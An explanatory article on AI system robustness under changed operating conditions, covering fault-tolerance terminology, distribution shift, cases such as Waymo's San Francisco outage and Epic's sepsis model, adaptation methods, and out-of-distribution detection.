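# Robustness of AI systems to changed operating conditions such as power failures and communication loss

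## What changes when operating conditions change

An AI system's operating conditions are the things outside its own program that it depends on. They include inputs of a familiar kind, electricity, usually a network, and often people or other software that answer its requests. Robustness, in the broad sense, is the degree to which a system still does its job acceptably when these conditions change. The concept applies to driverless cars and robots, to the data centres that train and run models, and to agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps by calling software tools. Much of the vocabulary comes from the engineering of fault-tolerant computers, which began in the early 1950s.

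On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic signals across San Francisco, and driverless taxis run by Waymo stopped in the road. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars standing mid-street with their hazard lights flashing. The cars were programmed to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, but according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they sometimes requested confirmation first, and the outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed.

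### Three kinds of change

Changes in operating conditions differ in where they enter the system. Some affect the inputs, as when snow hides the kerb, roadworks move a lane, or a hospital starts to admit older patients than those in a diagnostic model's training data. Every part of the machine still works and every message arrives in the right format, but the content is unfamiliar. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles, covers this case. It classes fog, rain, shadows and missed detections as safety hazards "without system faults", separate from hazards caused by malfunctions.

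In other cases the system loses a resource, such as mains power, the network or a sensor. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), the source of much of this vocabulary, classes power sources, communication links, cooling airflow and outside sources of time or position as infrastructure. Such a loss tends to be easy to detect, because a voltage drops or messages stop arriving.

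A supporting service can also change while power and network stay up. For example, a tool may return its results in a new format, a remote operator may take two minutes to answer instead of ten seconds, or the company that hosts a language model may put a new version behind the same address. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence. They measure system A's trust in system B by the extent to which A has no means of tolerating B's failures, and they describe this dependence as "perhaps unthinking or unwilling". By this definition, a developer trusts a hosted model completely, whether or not anyone decided to, when its answers go into the next step unchecked.

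A single event can cause all of these changes at once. Suppose the mains power fails in a warehouse where a robot runs on its own battery. The robot still has power, but the lights are out, so its cameras deliver near-black images. The wireless router has stopped, which cuts the robot's link to the dispatch server. The staff who normally clear blocked aisles are busy with forty other robots. Designers might overlook these effects because the robot has its own battery. In San Francisco, the dark traffic signals changed the cars' inputs and the backlog slowed a service, but Waymo did not report that the cars had lost power or connection.

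Lin and Zhang (2025), in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, describe a similar spread of failures within a single AI system. They divide the system into eleven layers, from hardware and power through system software, models and data to monitoring and agents, and argue that failures rarely stay in the layer where they start. A momentary loss of power can corrupt firmware, interrupt the flow of data and cause resets that disrupt coordination among agents. They cite no documented incidents for their examples from railways, hospitals and factories, so the scheme shows how failures could spread, but not how often they do.

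### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish three stages when something goes wrong: fault, error and failure. Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the cause of an error, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure as the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. Suppose the plug of the robot's front camera shakes loose, which is the fault. The software keeps the last image it received, which shows an empty aisle even though there is now a pallet in it. This outdated image in memory is the error. The failure occurs when the robot drives into the pallet. If the robot is parked instead, the outdated image does no harm and disappears at the next restart.

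A component's failure is a fault for whatever relies on that component, so the camera's failure is a fault in the robot, and the robot's failure to deliver a crate is a fault for the packing line. In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, an external fault harms a system only if the system has an internal fault, called a vulnerability, that allows the harm. For example, a power cut has little effect on a machine whose battery can run everything it needs. Designers are responsible for such vulnerabilities, though they can seldom prevent a blackout or a snowfall.

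The frozen image can lead to a silent failure, in which the system raises no error signal and carries on with wrong results. Avižienis and colleagues call this an unsignaled failure and use "silent" for a system that delivers no output at all. The difference matters when reading the older literature, because a system that has stopped is fairly easy to notice. The alarm can also fail, by missing a real loss or reporting one that never happened.

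### The limits of intended use

The operational design domain is the stated set of conditions for which engineers designed a system. For a campus shuttle, it might be mapped roads in daylight, without snow, at no more than 25 km/h. The European Commission's definition includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions and whether particular road features are present. Reliability engineering has long used the same idea. The standard definition that Lin and Zhang quote covers a system's required functions "under stated conditions for a specified period of time", so a reliability claim does not apply outside those conditions.

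Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it processes in use, as when a detector trained on summer photographs is first used in snow. It can occur without the system leaving its operational design domain, and the system can leave the domain without a shift. The shuttle can be inside its domain, on a mapped road in daylight, and encounter a new type of scooter absent from its training images. It can also cross the domain's boundary on the map into a street that looks like every other. The operational design domain is written down, and software can check much of it against a clock, a map and a rain sensor, but there is no written boundary for the training data.

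### What a system does after a fault

Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* that writers on automated driving often used "fail-operational" and "fail-safe" without definitions, or with conflicting ones. They proposed tests to decide which term applies. In these tests, *f* is a particular combination of faults, and a state is safe if the system poses no unreasonable risk in it. The operability *o*(*f*) is 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its function, 0 if it is in a safe state but no longer provides its function, and −1 otherwise. Where *o*(*f*) = 1, they also compare the performance still available, *p*ₐ(*f*), with the nominal performance *p*ₙₒₘ that engineers expect of the fault-free system.

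| Behaviour under faults *f* | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | *o*(*f*) = 1 and *p*ₐ(*f*) ≥ *p*ₙₒₘ | One of two steering motors drops out; the other supplies all the torque the car needs |
| Fail-degraded | *o*(*f*) = 1 and *p*ₐ(*f*) < *p*ₙₒₘ | An engine's limp-home mode allows the trip to continue at reduced speed |
| Fail-safe | *o*(*f*) = 0 | A faulty steering motor goes to zero torque and no longer acts on the steering |
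| Fail-unsafe | *o*(*f*) = −1 | The only steering motor jams at speed |

Graceful degradation means keeping a reduced but safe service when something is lost, and it matches the fail-degraded row in the table. Some engineers use "fail-operational" more loosely than it is used in the table, for any system that keeps working for as long as safety requires, such as a car whose backup computer can steer it to the roadside after the main one fails. The looser sense is the useful one for machines that cannot simply stop.

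The label also depends on whether it describes a component or the system containing it. The motor that dropped out is fail-safe, while the steering system around it may be fail-operational. In an illustrative case, the car needs 10 units of torque. If the second motor can supply all 10, the steering is fail-operational and the passengers notice nothing. If it can supply only 6, but the car can still travel safely on that, the steering is fail-degraded.

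The label always applies to a particular combination of faults. Twenty possible faults allow more than a million combinations, and Stolte and colleagues point out that a single uncovered combination is enough to invalidate a claim about the whole system. The car industry regularly assumes that only one fault occurs at a time, which leaves twenty cases to check. A blackout can break this assumption by causing several faults at once.

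A road vehicle that cannot complete its trip is meant to end up in a minimal risk condition, which the European Commission defines as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". The manoeuvre that brings it there is called the minimal risk manoeuvre. *Minimal risk condition* (2020), from the British standards body BSI, lists mechanical breakdown, failure of the driving system and departure from the operational design domain among the reasons for ending a trip. UN drafting papers do not settle on an exact end point. One proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, suggests stopping in lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot as possibilities. Another, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* entry on a 2026 draft, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated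 risk condition".

The newer term, "minimal risk condition", rightly implies less safety than the older one. Stolte and colleagues observe that it describes the state a vehicle reaches after its safety mechanisms have acted, and that the remaining risk may exceed the accepted threshold. For example, a car stopped in a live traffic lane is stable but may still be unsafe.

### Robustness, fault tolerance and resilience

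People often use "robustness", "fault tolerance" and "resilience" interchangeably, but the terms describe different ways a system can perform through a disturbance. A system is robust in the narrow sense if its performance stays about level when conditions change, as with a detector that finds pedestrians as well in rain as in sunshine. A system is fault tolerant if, when a part fails, a spare or a vote among copies masks the fault so that users see no difference. A resilient system's performance may drop, provided that it recovers. For example, a service that normally answers 100 requests a second, drops to 40 for ten minutes and then returns to 100 leaves 36,000 requests unanswered (illustrative figures), which is acceptable for some uses.

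Usage of the terms "robustness" and "resilience" varies. Avižienis and colleagues define robustness as dependability with respect to external faults, which covers more than constant performance. In *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie presents a separate framework for resilience that addresses the problems of ubiquitous computing.

Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking faults can conceal a progressive and eventually fatal loss of spares. A computer with three units that vote on each result still works perfectly with one unit dead, but if its operators don't know about the failure, the system will be much weaker than they believe when the next fault occurs. Systems therefore need to detect faults even when they mask them well.

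### Why learned components make this harder

Conventional software has a written specification, at least in principle. A programmer who knows that a temperature reading must lie between −40 and 85 °C can write a check that reports an error when the reading is 900. A learned component gets its behaviour from examples, and nobody has written the equivalent rule for it. It returns an answer, often a confident one, for any input of the right size and format.

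A simple image classifier shows how this happens. Suppose it distinguishes red, amber and green traffic signals. It computes a raw score for each colour, then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. For a photograph of an unlit signal, the scores might be 2, 0 and 0 (illustrative figures). Since e² is about 7.39, the probability of red is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1 + 1), or 79%. The three probabilities must add up to 100%, so the classifier cannot answer "none of these", and the 79% only measures how red compares with amber and green. A careful developer will add a fourth class for unlit signals, but the classifier may still encounter signals that fit none of the four classes, such as one that a road crew has wrapped in black plastic or turned to face a wall.

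The definitions above allow for this problem but do not solve it. Avižienis and colleagues say a service fails when it violates its specification, but also when the specification did not adequately describe the system's purpose. People may recognise the second kind of failure only from its consequences, and it is close to the normal case for learned components. The taxonomy of Stolte and colleagues assumes a sufficient specification and a complete account of the technology's limitations, which designers of learned systems have difficulty producing.

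Redundancy also becomes less effective. Identical copies protect against hardware faults if the components fail independently, but not against repeatable design faults, for which Avižienis and colleagues prescribe separately designed channels. Three copies of one trained model, given the same photograph, will all misread the dark traffic signal as red, so voting among them will not catch the error. Fully automated vehicles also lack the oldest fallback, a driver who can take over.

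Ordinary programs also fail silently, and a learned model may handle a scene for which no programmer would have written a rule. But the model's output looks the same whether it has handled the scene or failed, so an engineer must check something other than the output to tell which happened.

### From change to recovery

When operating conditions change, a system must detect the change, switch to a fallback and then recover, and any of these steps can fail. A runtime monitor, a component that checks the system during operation, must detect the change. The fallback is a simpler behaviour or component that takes over when normal operation is no longer justified. Recovery means resuming normal work from a state that the operators have reason to believe is sound. For the robot with the loose camera plug, the monitor might compare the time stamps of successive images, the fallback would be to stop,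 and recovery would mean pushing the plug back in, discarding the stale image and taking a new one before the robot moves again.

Makers also need evidence in advance that the sequence will work. UNECE adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules build on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

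Such evidence has to account for coverage, which Avižienis and colleagues define as the probability that a protective technique is effective, given that the fault or error has occurred. When protection depends on a sequence of steps, their coverages multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 changes reach a fleet in a year, that its designers foresaw the type of 900 of them, and, pessimistically, that every unforeseen change ends badly. Monitors catch 95% of the 900, or 855, and the fallback works in 98% of those, or about 838. Of the 162 changes that end badly, 17 are due to failures of the fallback, 45 to missed detections and 100 to unforeseen conditions. Better fallbacks and monitors can reduce the 17 and the 45, but the 100 will fall only if designers foresee more conditions. Tests limited to the conditions already foreseen cannot show how many changes fall outside them.

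## How models lose accuracy when their inputs change

A model's overall accuracy depends on its mix of inputs, so it can fall even when the model does not change. Suppose a pedestrian detector is right on 95% of daytime images and 70% of night images (illustrative figures). When 10% of images are taken at night, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70%, or 92.5%. If that share rises to 60% in winter, accuracy falls to 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70%, or 80%. The detector then makes 20 errors per hundred images instead of 7.5, although its accuracy on daytime images and on night images is the same as before.

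### Covariate, label and concept shift

Statisticians describe such changes with three probabilities. If x is the input, such as an image, and y is the correct answer, p(x) is how often each input occurs, p(y) is how often each answer occurs, and p(y|x) is the probability of an answer given the input. The joint probability p(x, y) equals both p(y|x) × p(x) and p(x|y) × p(y). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines three types of distribution shift by which of these factors changes and which stays fixed.

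Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays the same. The winter images are an example because more of them are dark, but a pedestrian in a dark scene is still labeled a pedestrian. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives another example from traffic-signal control, where a neural network receives the number of vehicles in each lane. If traffic volume changes, the network receives counts unlike those in its training data.

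Label shift, or prior probability shift, is a change in p(y) while p(x|y) stays the same. Suppose a diagnostic model flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. In a ward of 1,000 patients of whom 100 are ill, it flags 90 ill and 90 healthy patients, so half of its alarms are correct. In a second ward of the same size, where the illness looks the same but only 20 patients have it, the model flags 18 ill and 98 healthy patients, so about 16% of its alarms are correct.

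Concept shift is a change in p(y|x) while p(x) stays the same. If a hospital adopts a new definition of a disease, the same patient record can get a different label. In the traffic example, the same vehicle counts may lead to a different flow over the next few minutes than they did during training. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) calls this perhaps the most difficult shift to adapt to, because supervised models are trained to estimate p(y|x). It is also hard to notice, since the inputs look the same and the change appears only in the outcomes.

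### Importance weighting

If only p(x) has changed, a developer can calculate the effect from old data. Let p(x) be the frequency of an input in training and q(x) its frequency in the new setting. Then:

average loss in the new setting = training average of [q(x) / p(x)] × loss

Here, loss is any measure of the error on one example. Multiplying by the ratio replaces each input's old frequency with its new one. For the detector, each day image gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44, and each night image gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.1, or 6. The weighted accuracy is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%, so the developer could have predicted the winter figure in summer. Importance weighting uses the same ratios during training, so that errors on night images count for more.

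Weighting the images makes the estimate noisier. Among 1,000 labelled images, the 100 night images now carry 60% of the total weight. The usual formula for effective sample size divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. Here it gives about 265, which means the estimate is about as precise as one based on 265 images drawn from the new setting.

The method fails when the new inputs never occurred in training. If training included no night images, p(x) is zero for every night scene and the ratio is undefined. The software may not report an error, because it only calculates weights for images it has. It would give all the day images equal weight, rescale the weights to average 1, and predict 95%. It also becomes impossible to check the assumption that p(y|x) has stayed the same. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) notes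 that existing measures of a change in p(y|x) are ill-defined when old and new inputs do not overlap, because there is no shared input at which to compare the answers. The paper's alternative pairs old inputs with nearby new ones, so it depends on a sensible measure of distance.

### How much accuracy current models lose

In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with noise, blur, weather effects and compression added at several strengths. WILDS, a 2021 collection of datasets, covers changes that arise naturally, such as when tissue slides come from a hospital that was not in the training data. Both were released before today's vision-language models, which answer questions about images.

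In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested eleven open vision-language models under 133 kinds and strengths of image corruption. In the main comparison, nine of the models answered 85% to 91% of 869 multiple-choice questions correctly with clean images. The worst corruption lowered each model's accuracy by 26 to 34 percentage points. Most mild corruptions had little effect, but how bad an image looked to a person predicted the loss of accuracy poorly. Severe darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, mild "glass blur" by 8.1, and turning the picture upside down by 10.3.

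Corruptions that resampled or warped the image reduced accuracy the most. Saxena and colleagues hypothesize that this is because the models divide an image into small patches, and warping disturbs the structure inside each patch. An ordinary software step can also resample an image, so accuracy might fall after an update to the image pipeline even if the weather and the camera haven't changed.

In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested thirteen models and found that mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while making the models' probabilities less reliable. Some of the gains came from unstable switches between wrong and right answers. A small drop in a benchmark score, or none, is therefore weak evidence that a model remains reliable when a sensor degrades.

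Robot models also complete fewer tasks when their inputs change. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) takes a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks and varies the camera viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the wording of instructions, the lighting, the background, the sensor noise and the layout of objects. In *RoboSeed* (2026), the model ABot-M0 completes 96.75% of the standard tasks but 80.03% of the 10,030 variants, without extra training. It succeeds 94.92% of the time under changed lighting but only 65.67% from a changed camera viewpoint. The categories differ in difficulty, so these figures do not prove that changes in viewpoint are inherently harder to handle than changes in lighting.

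Other models also do much worse when the camera view changes. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) scores 98.2% on the original tasks and 87.8% across the variants, but only 60.9% under camera shifts. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), changes in lighting, background and sensor noise each lowered one model's success rate by less than 2 points, while camera changes reduced it to 9.8%. A knocked camera bracket could therefore disable a robot even if the images still arrive intact. Sensor noise is a more moderate problem for the baseline model in *JevVLA* (2026), which succeeds on 81.57% of the noisy variants.

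These are simulations, and field evidence is much less systematic. In May 2026, Waymo suspended its driverless taxi service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather, after some cars had driven into flooded areas. SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026) reports a recall over the flooding problem two weeks earlier. The incidents show that weather can cause a widely deployed system to fail, but they cannot be turned into an accuracy figure without a count of the flooded roads that cars avoided.

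### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, the software company Epic Systems released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

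Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled figure of 0.65 from outside studies. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that individual results ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Changed inputs are one possible reason for the gap. Another is that the original model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so it may have learned partly from clinicians who already suspected sepsis.

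Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. Each site had first tuned the new model on its own past patients, which directly addresses distribution shift. No site ran the new model untuned, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from the tuning.

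Even after tuning, the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases varied widely between sites. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, so a hospital that copied another's alarm threshold could miss many more patients than it expected. At these thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the flagged encounters were sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour without a blood-count result, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. This excluded between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The reported accuracy therefore applies to patients whose inputs were available.

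### Broader training data and augmentation

The most direct remedy is to train on more of the conditions the system will meet. A developer lists the expected conditions, collects examples of each, and fills gaps by adding altered copies of existing examples, a technique called augmentation. To prepare for night driving, the developer might darken daytime photographs, add sensor noise, and keep the original labels.

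Training on altered images assumes that the alterations resemble the real change and leave the correct answer intact. Darkening a daytime photograph does not add headlight glare, so a detector trained on such images may still fail on a wet road at night. Mirroring a sign that points left makes it point right, so the model learns an error if the label stays the same. Saxena and colleagues recommend more resampling, warping and blur during training, since their results suggest that common colour alterations also miss the most damaging cases.

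Training on too wide a range of inputs can also reduce accuracy. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) describes an experiment on simple regression, in which a model must predict a number from example pairs. Models trained on values between −5 and 5 or between −10 and 10 stayed accurate over a much wider range than a model trained between −1 and 1. Training between −100 and 100 produced large errors even on values inside that range. This setting also made the target numbers far larger and more variable, so the errors may come from the training procedure rather than the wide range itself. The result still shows that adding a condition to the training data does not guarantee that a model handles it.

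### Distributionally robust optimisation

Ordinary training minimises the average error on the training data. Distributionally robust optimisation instead minimises the error under the worst of a chosen set of possible future distributions. In a common version, the developer divides the data into groups, measures the model's error on each, and repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce the error on the group where it is highest.

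Suppose the developer of the pedestrian detector can choose between the existing model, which is 95% accurate by day and 70% at night, and an alternative that is 90% accurate by day and 80% at night (illustrative figures). Ordinary training on data with 10% night images favours the existing model because its overall accuracy on that data is 92.5%, compared with 89% for the alternative (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 80%).

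The robust method selects the alternative model because it has higher accuracy on its worst group. The alternative is 3.5 points less accurate overall than the other model if night images stay at 10% of the total, but at 60% it is more accurate, with 84% compared to 80%. The two models are equally accurate when a third of the images are taken at night.

The method protects only against the distributions in the chosen set. If the groups are day and night, it gives no assurance about floods. If the set is very wide, the model becomes less accurate in everyday conditions for the sake of protection against conditions that may never occur. *Contextures* (2025) limits its analysis to changes in the mix of known groups, on the grounds that developers rarely use a model on a completely new distribution without further training. That assumption is reasonable for a planned move to a new hospital, but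 not for a sudden storm, when there is no time for further training.

Methods designed for unfamiliar data also have a mixed record against ordinary training. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) cites recent studies in which ordinary training matched or beat them. It attributes this to hidden confounding, where an unrecorded factor influences both inputs and outcomes. For example, staffing levels might affect both the tests a hospital orders and how its patients fare. Many specialised methods look for relationships that hold in every environment, but Reddy and colleagues prove that under such confounding a model must also learn relationships specific to each environment.

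### Adaptation during use

Test-time adaptation changes a model while it is in use, without correct answers to learn from. In a common form, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters after each batch of inputs to make its predictions for that batch more confident. This method assumes that most of the predictions are already right. If a model gives a bus a 60% probability of being a truck, the adjustment raises that probability, and the model becomes more likely to mislabel the next bus. Over a long period, such errors can build up until the model assigns every input to a few classes, which researchers call model collapse.

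*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) measures this on long streams of images whose corruption changes gradually. The table gives the accuracy of one image classifier, a vision transformer, with and without the adaptation method ETA.

| Method | Easy stream | Medium stream | Hard stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 54.92% | 41.74% | 14.83% |
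| ETA | 45.07% | 33.71% | 1.22% |
| ETA with resets at fixed intervals | 59.99% | 50.50% | 23.27% |
| ETA with resets when collapse threatens | 60.58% | 51.63% | 24.45% |

Adaptation alone was worse than leaving the model unchanged on all three streams. Restoring the original parameters at intervals made adaptation better than no adaptation. The method in the last row, from Lim and colleagues, detects when predictions concentrate on a few classes and then resets mainly the layers nearest the output, so that the model keeps some of what it has learned. It was still wrong on about three-quarters of the hard images.

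*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no collapse in three methods over a stream of 256 batches. The accuracy of one of them, Tent, rose from 74.37% to 76.37% when the same noise returned later in the stream. Test length probably explains much of the disagreement with Lim and colleagues, who plot results over as many as 110,000 batches. The two tests also used different image collections.

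Another safeguard is to adapt the model using answers from a slowly changing copy of it, called a teacher. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) finds that this works over common test lengths but does not stop errors from accumulating over longer ones. A teacher that never changes often prevents collapse but sometimes slows adaptation. Errors also accumulate in text models, and *CTTA-T* (2025) attributes this to unreliable labels that the models generate for themselves. A short trial is therefore poor evidence that an adaptive system will stay accurate for months.

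### Retraining

Retraining uses labeled data, which makes it safer but slower than adaptation. Developers collect recent inputs, label them, train a new version, test it on separate data and replace the old one. They assume the labels will arrive soon enough and the coming months will resemble the recent past. A detector retrained only on summer images may perform worse the following winter.

A system can also contaminate the labels used to retrain it. Wong and colleagues warn that sepsis alerts may affect when clinicians order antibiotics or cultures, and those orders are part of the definition of a sepsis case. Retraining on such records could teach a model to predict the effects of its own alerts.

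The data used to select a model also affects its accuracy when inputs change. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) studied eight prediction tasks with natural shifts, such as predicting flight delays in 2024 from data for 2016 to 2022. They enlarged the training sets from 10,000 to as many as ten million examples. When they selected models using data close to the final test conditions, accuracy under shift generally improved or stayed level. When they selected models using data from the training period, larger training sets continued to improve accuracy on old conditions but reduced it on new ones in several tasks. This divergence began at around one million examples and was strongest in neural networks. A team that retrains on more data but tests only on data from the training period can therefore miss a loss of accuracy in use.

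### Whether scale solves the problem

Some researchers expect larger models and broader data to remove most of these losses. The best evidence for this view concerns pre-training, in which a model learns from a large general dataset before it learns a specific task. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), pre-training raised the accuracy of four specialised methods on real-world datasets by between 12 and 22 percentage points, with one method rising from 40.41% to 62.15%. The pre-trained methods were within 6 points of one another, so the starting model affected accuracy more than the choice of method did.

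*StarVLA-α* (2026) supports the same view for robots. Its models outperformed earlier ones on LIBERO-Plus after training only on the standard tasks, which the paper attributes to the strong vision-language model they are built on. Rubachev and colleagues also found that more training data usually helped under shift, and in some tasks it kept helping up to the largest datasets they tried.

The evidence that having more parameters helps is weaker. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), larger conventional classifiers did no better on Camelyon17, the tissue-slide task from WILDS. Rubachev and colleagues found that neural networks needed only about 100,000 parameters to get the best results on shifted data in most of their datasets, although larger networks did better on familiar data. The robot results also have another possible explanation. *Decoupling the Declarative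 from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* attributes the robustness gap it measured to how the vision-language model's signal reaches the part that controls movement, rather than to the vision-language model itself.

The results of Saxena and colleagues help to reconcile the two sides. Among three Qwen models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters, the larger models made fewer errors under corruption overall, but their worst losses were no smaller. These were 26.3, 30.2 and 29.4 points respectively. The tests included no models above 30 billion parameters, so they do not establish how the largest commercial models behave.

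Broader data helps most when it includes the conditions a system will later meet, but expanding a system's use also exposes it to new conditions. Waymo's fleet has grown fivefold to nearly 4,000 cars in 15 metropolitan areas, and Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* reports that unfamiliar situations are becoming more common. On 4 July 2026, at least two of the cars drove over exploding fireworks in San Francisco. Waymo calls such events edge cases and claims 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Both claims can be true, because a system can have a low average crash rate and still perform poorly in rare conditions. But a federal regulator has disputed the "edge case" label for emergency scenes, writing that they "are not rare or extreme".

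## How a system can tell that conditions have changed

A runtime monitor has to detect two kinds of change. Inputs may stop resembling the training data, so the monitor has to check their content for signs of a problem. A component or connection may also stop working, and then the only sign is a missing message. Neither sign is conclusive, because an unusual input may be harmless and a missing message may only be late. Engineers therefore have to choose an alarm threshold, and lowering it to catch more real changes usually produces more false alarms.

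### Scores for a single input

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising individual inputs that differ from the training data. The simplest method uses a classifier's confidence, which is the highest of its class probabilities. For the image of the unlit traffic signal described earlier, the classifier's raw scores were 2, 0 and 0 for red, amber and green, which gave a confidence of 79%. A monitor that flags every image with confidence below 90% would catch this one.

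Confidence depends only on the differences between the raw scores. A second image with scores of 6, 4 and 4 also gets 79%, even though it matches all three colours more strongly. The energy score reflects this stronger match. It is the natural logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the raw scores, which is 2.24 for the first image and 6.24 for the second. A low value suggests that the image matches none of the classes well.

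Other methods use features, the list of numbers that a network computes from an image before it assigns a class. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features *v* lie from the average *μ* of the training features, relative to their normal spread:

d(*v*) = √[(*v* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*v* − *μ*)]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For a single feature with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, a value of 16 is at distance 3.

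Developers usually set the threshold for any of these scores so that the detector accepts 95% of normal examples held back from training. The false-alarm rate then stays near 5% as long as normal inputs in use resemble those examples. This method doesn't guarantee how many abnormal inputs the detector will catch, because it uses none to set the threshold.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that using a classifier to detect unfamiliar inputs is fundamentally flawed, because a classifier learns only what separates the known classes. It can assign low confidence to a blurred but ordinary red signal and high confidence to a round red advertisement.

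### How often an alarm is right

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is abnormal, and a detector flags 95% of abnormal inputs and 5% of normal ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it correctly flags 95 of the 100 abnormal ones and wrongly flags 4,995 of the 99,900 normal ones. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, about 2%, are correct.

If the detector caught all 100 abnormal inputs, the share of its alarms that are correct would stay at about 2%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise that share to 49%. The share also rises when abnormal inputs are more common. If 1 input in 10 is abnormal, as might happen in a snowstorm, the original detector's alarms are correct 68% of the time.

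A monitor can also wait for three alarms in a row. If successive images were independent, the probability of three false alarms in a row would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But video frames a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same scene, so whatever caused the first false alarm will probably cause the next two.

### Detectors that fail in new settings

Researchers often compare detectors by AUROC, the measure used above for the sepsis model. Here it measures how well a detector separates abnormal inputs from normal ones. *SABRE* (Wisell and Sekeh, 2026) tested nine detectors on CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared feature space. The detectors first had to distinguish photographs of 100 familiar categories from wildlife photographs, and then five familiar types of bowel tissue from unfamiliar types.

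| Detector | Photographs | Tissue slides | Tissue slides from other scanners and sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 87.9% | 29.9% | 34.9% |
| Match to class names (MCM) | 97.7% | 31.2% | 37.2% |
| Energy | 98.5% | 43.6% | 67.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 93.1% | 79.6% | 70.8% |

Three of these detectors scored below 50% on the first set of tissue slides, meaning they usually rated familiar tissue as more abnormal than unfamiliar tissue. A developer relying on the results for photographs would have chosen the energy score. Mahalanobis distance did better, but it scored only 53.5% on tissue from another, unrelated source, and none of the nine detectors scored much higher there.

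Wisell and Sekeh propose testing each detector on a labelled sample from the new setting and ignoring any that do no better than chance. On the first set of tissue slides, this raised the AUROC of a combined detector from 51.8% to 76.3%. Their system uses language-model agents to choose which detectors to run, but random choice with the same weights did just as well, so the gain came from the labelled sample. A sample of fifty examples was enough, but it has to include abnormal inputs, so the method does not help with unforeseen changes.

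*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) compared seven detectors across seventeen datasets. With thresholds set to accept 95% of normal inputs, every detector missed at least 89% of abnormal inputs on at least one dataset.

They trace many of these reversals to the property of confidence described above. On a set of bird photographs, a detector based on the highest raw score missed 2% of abnormal images. MCM, which like confidence uses only differences between scores, missed 23%, although it did better on ImageNet, the usual benchmark. Combining both kinds of evidence required no abnormal examples and lowered MCM's average miss rate from 42.6% to 30.5%, which still leaves almost a third of abnormal inputs undetected.

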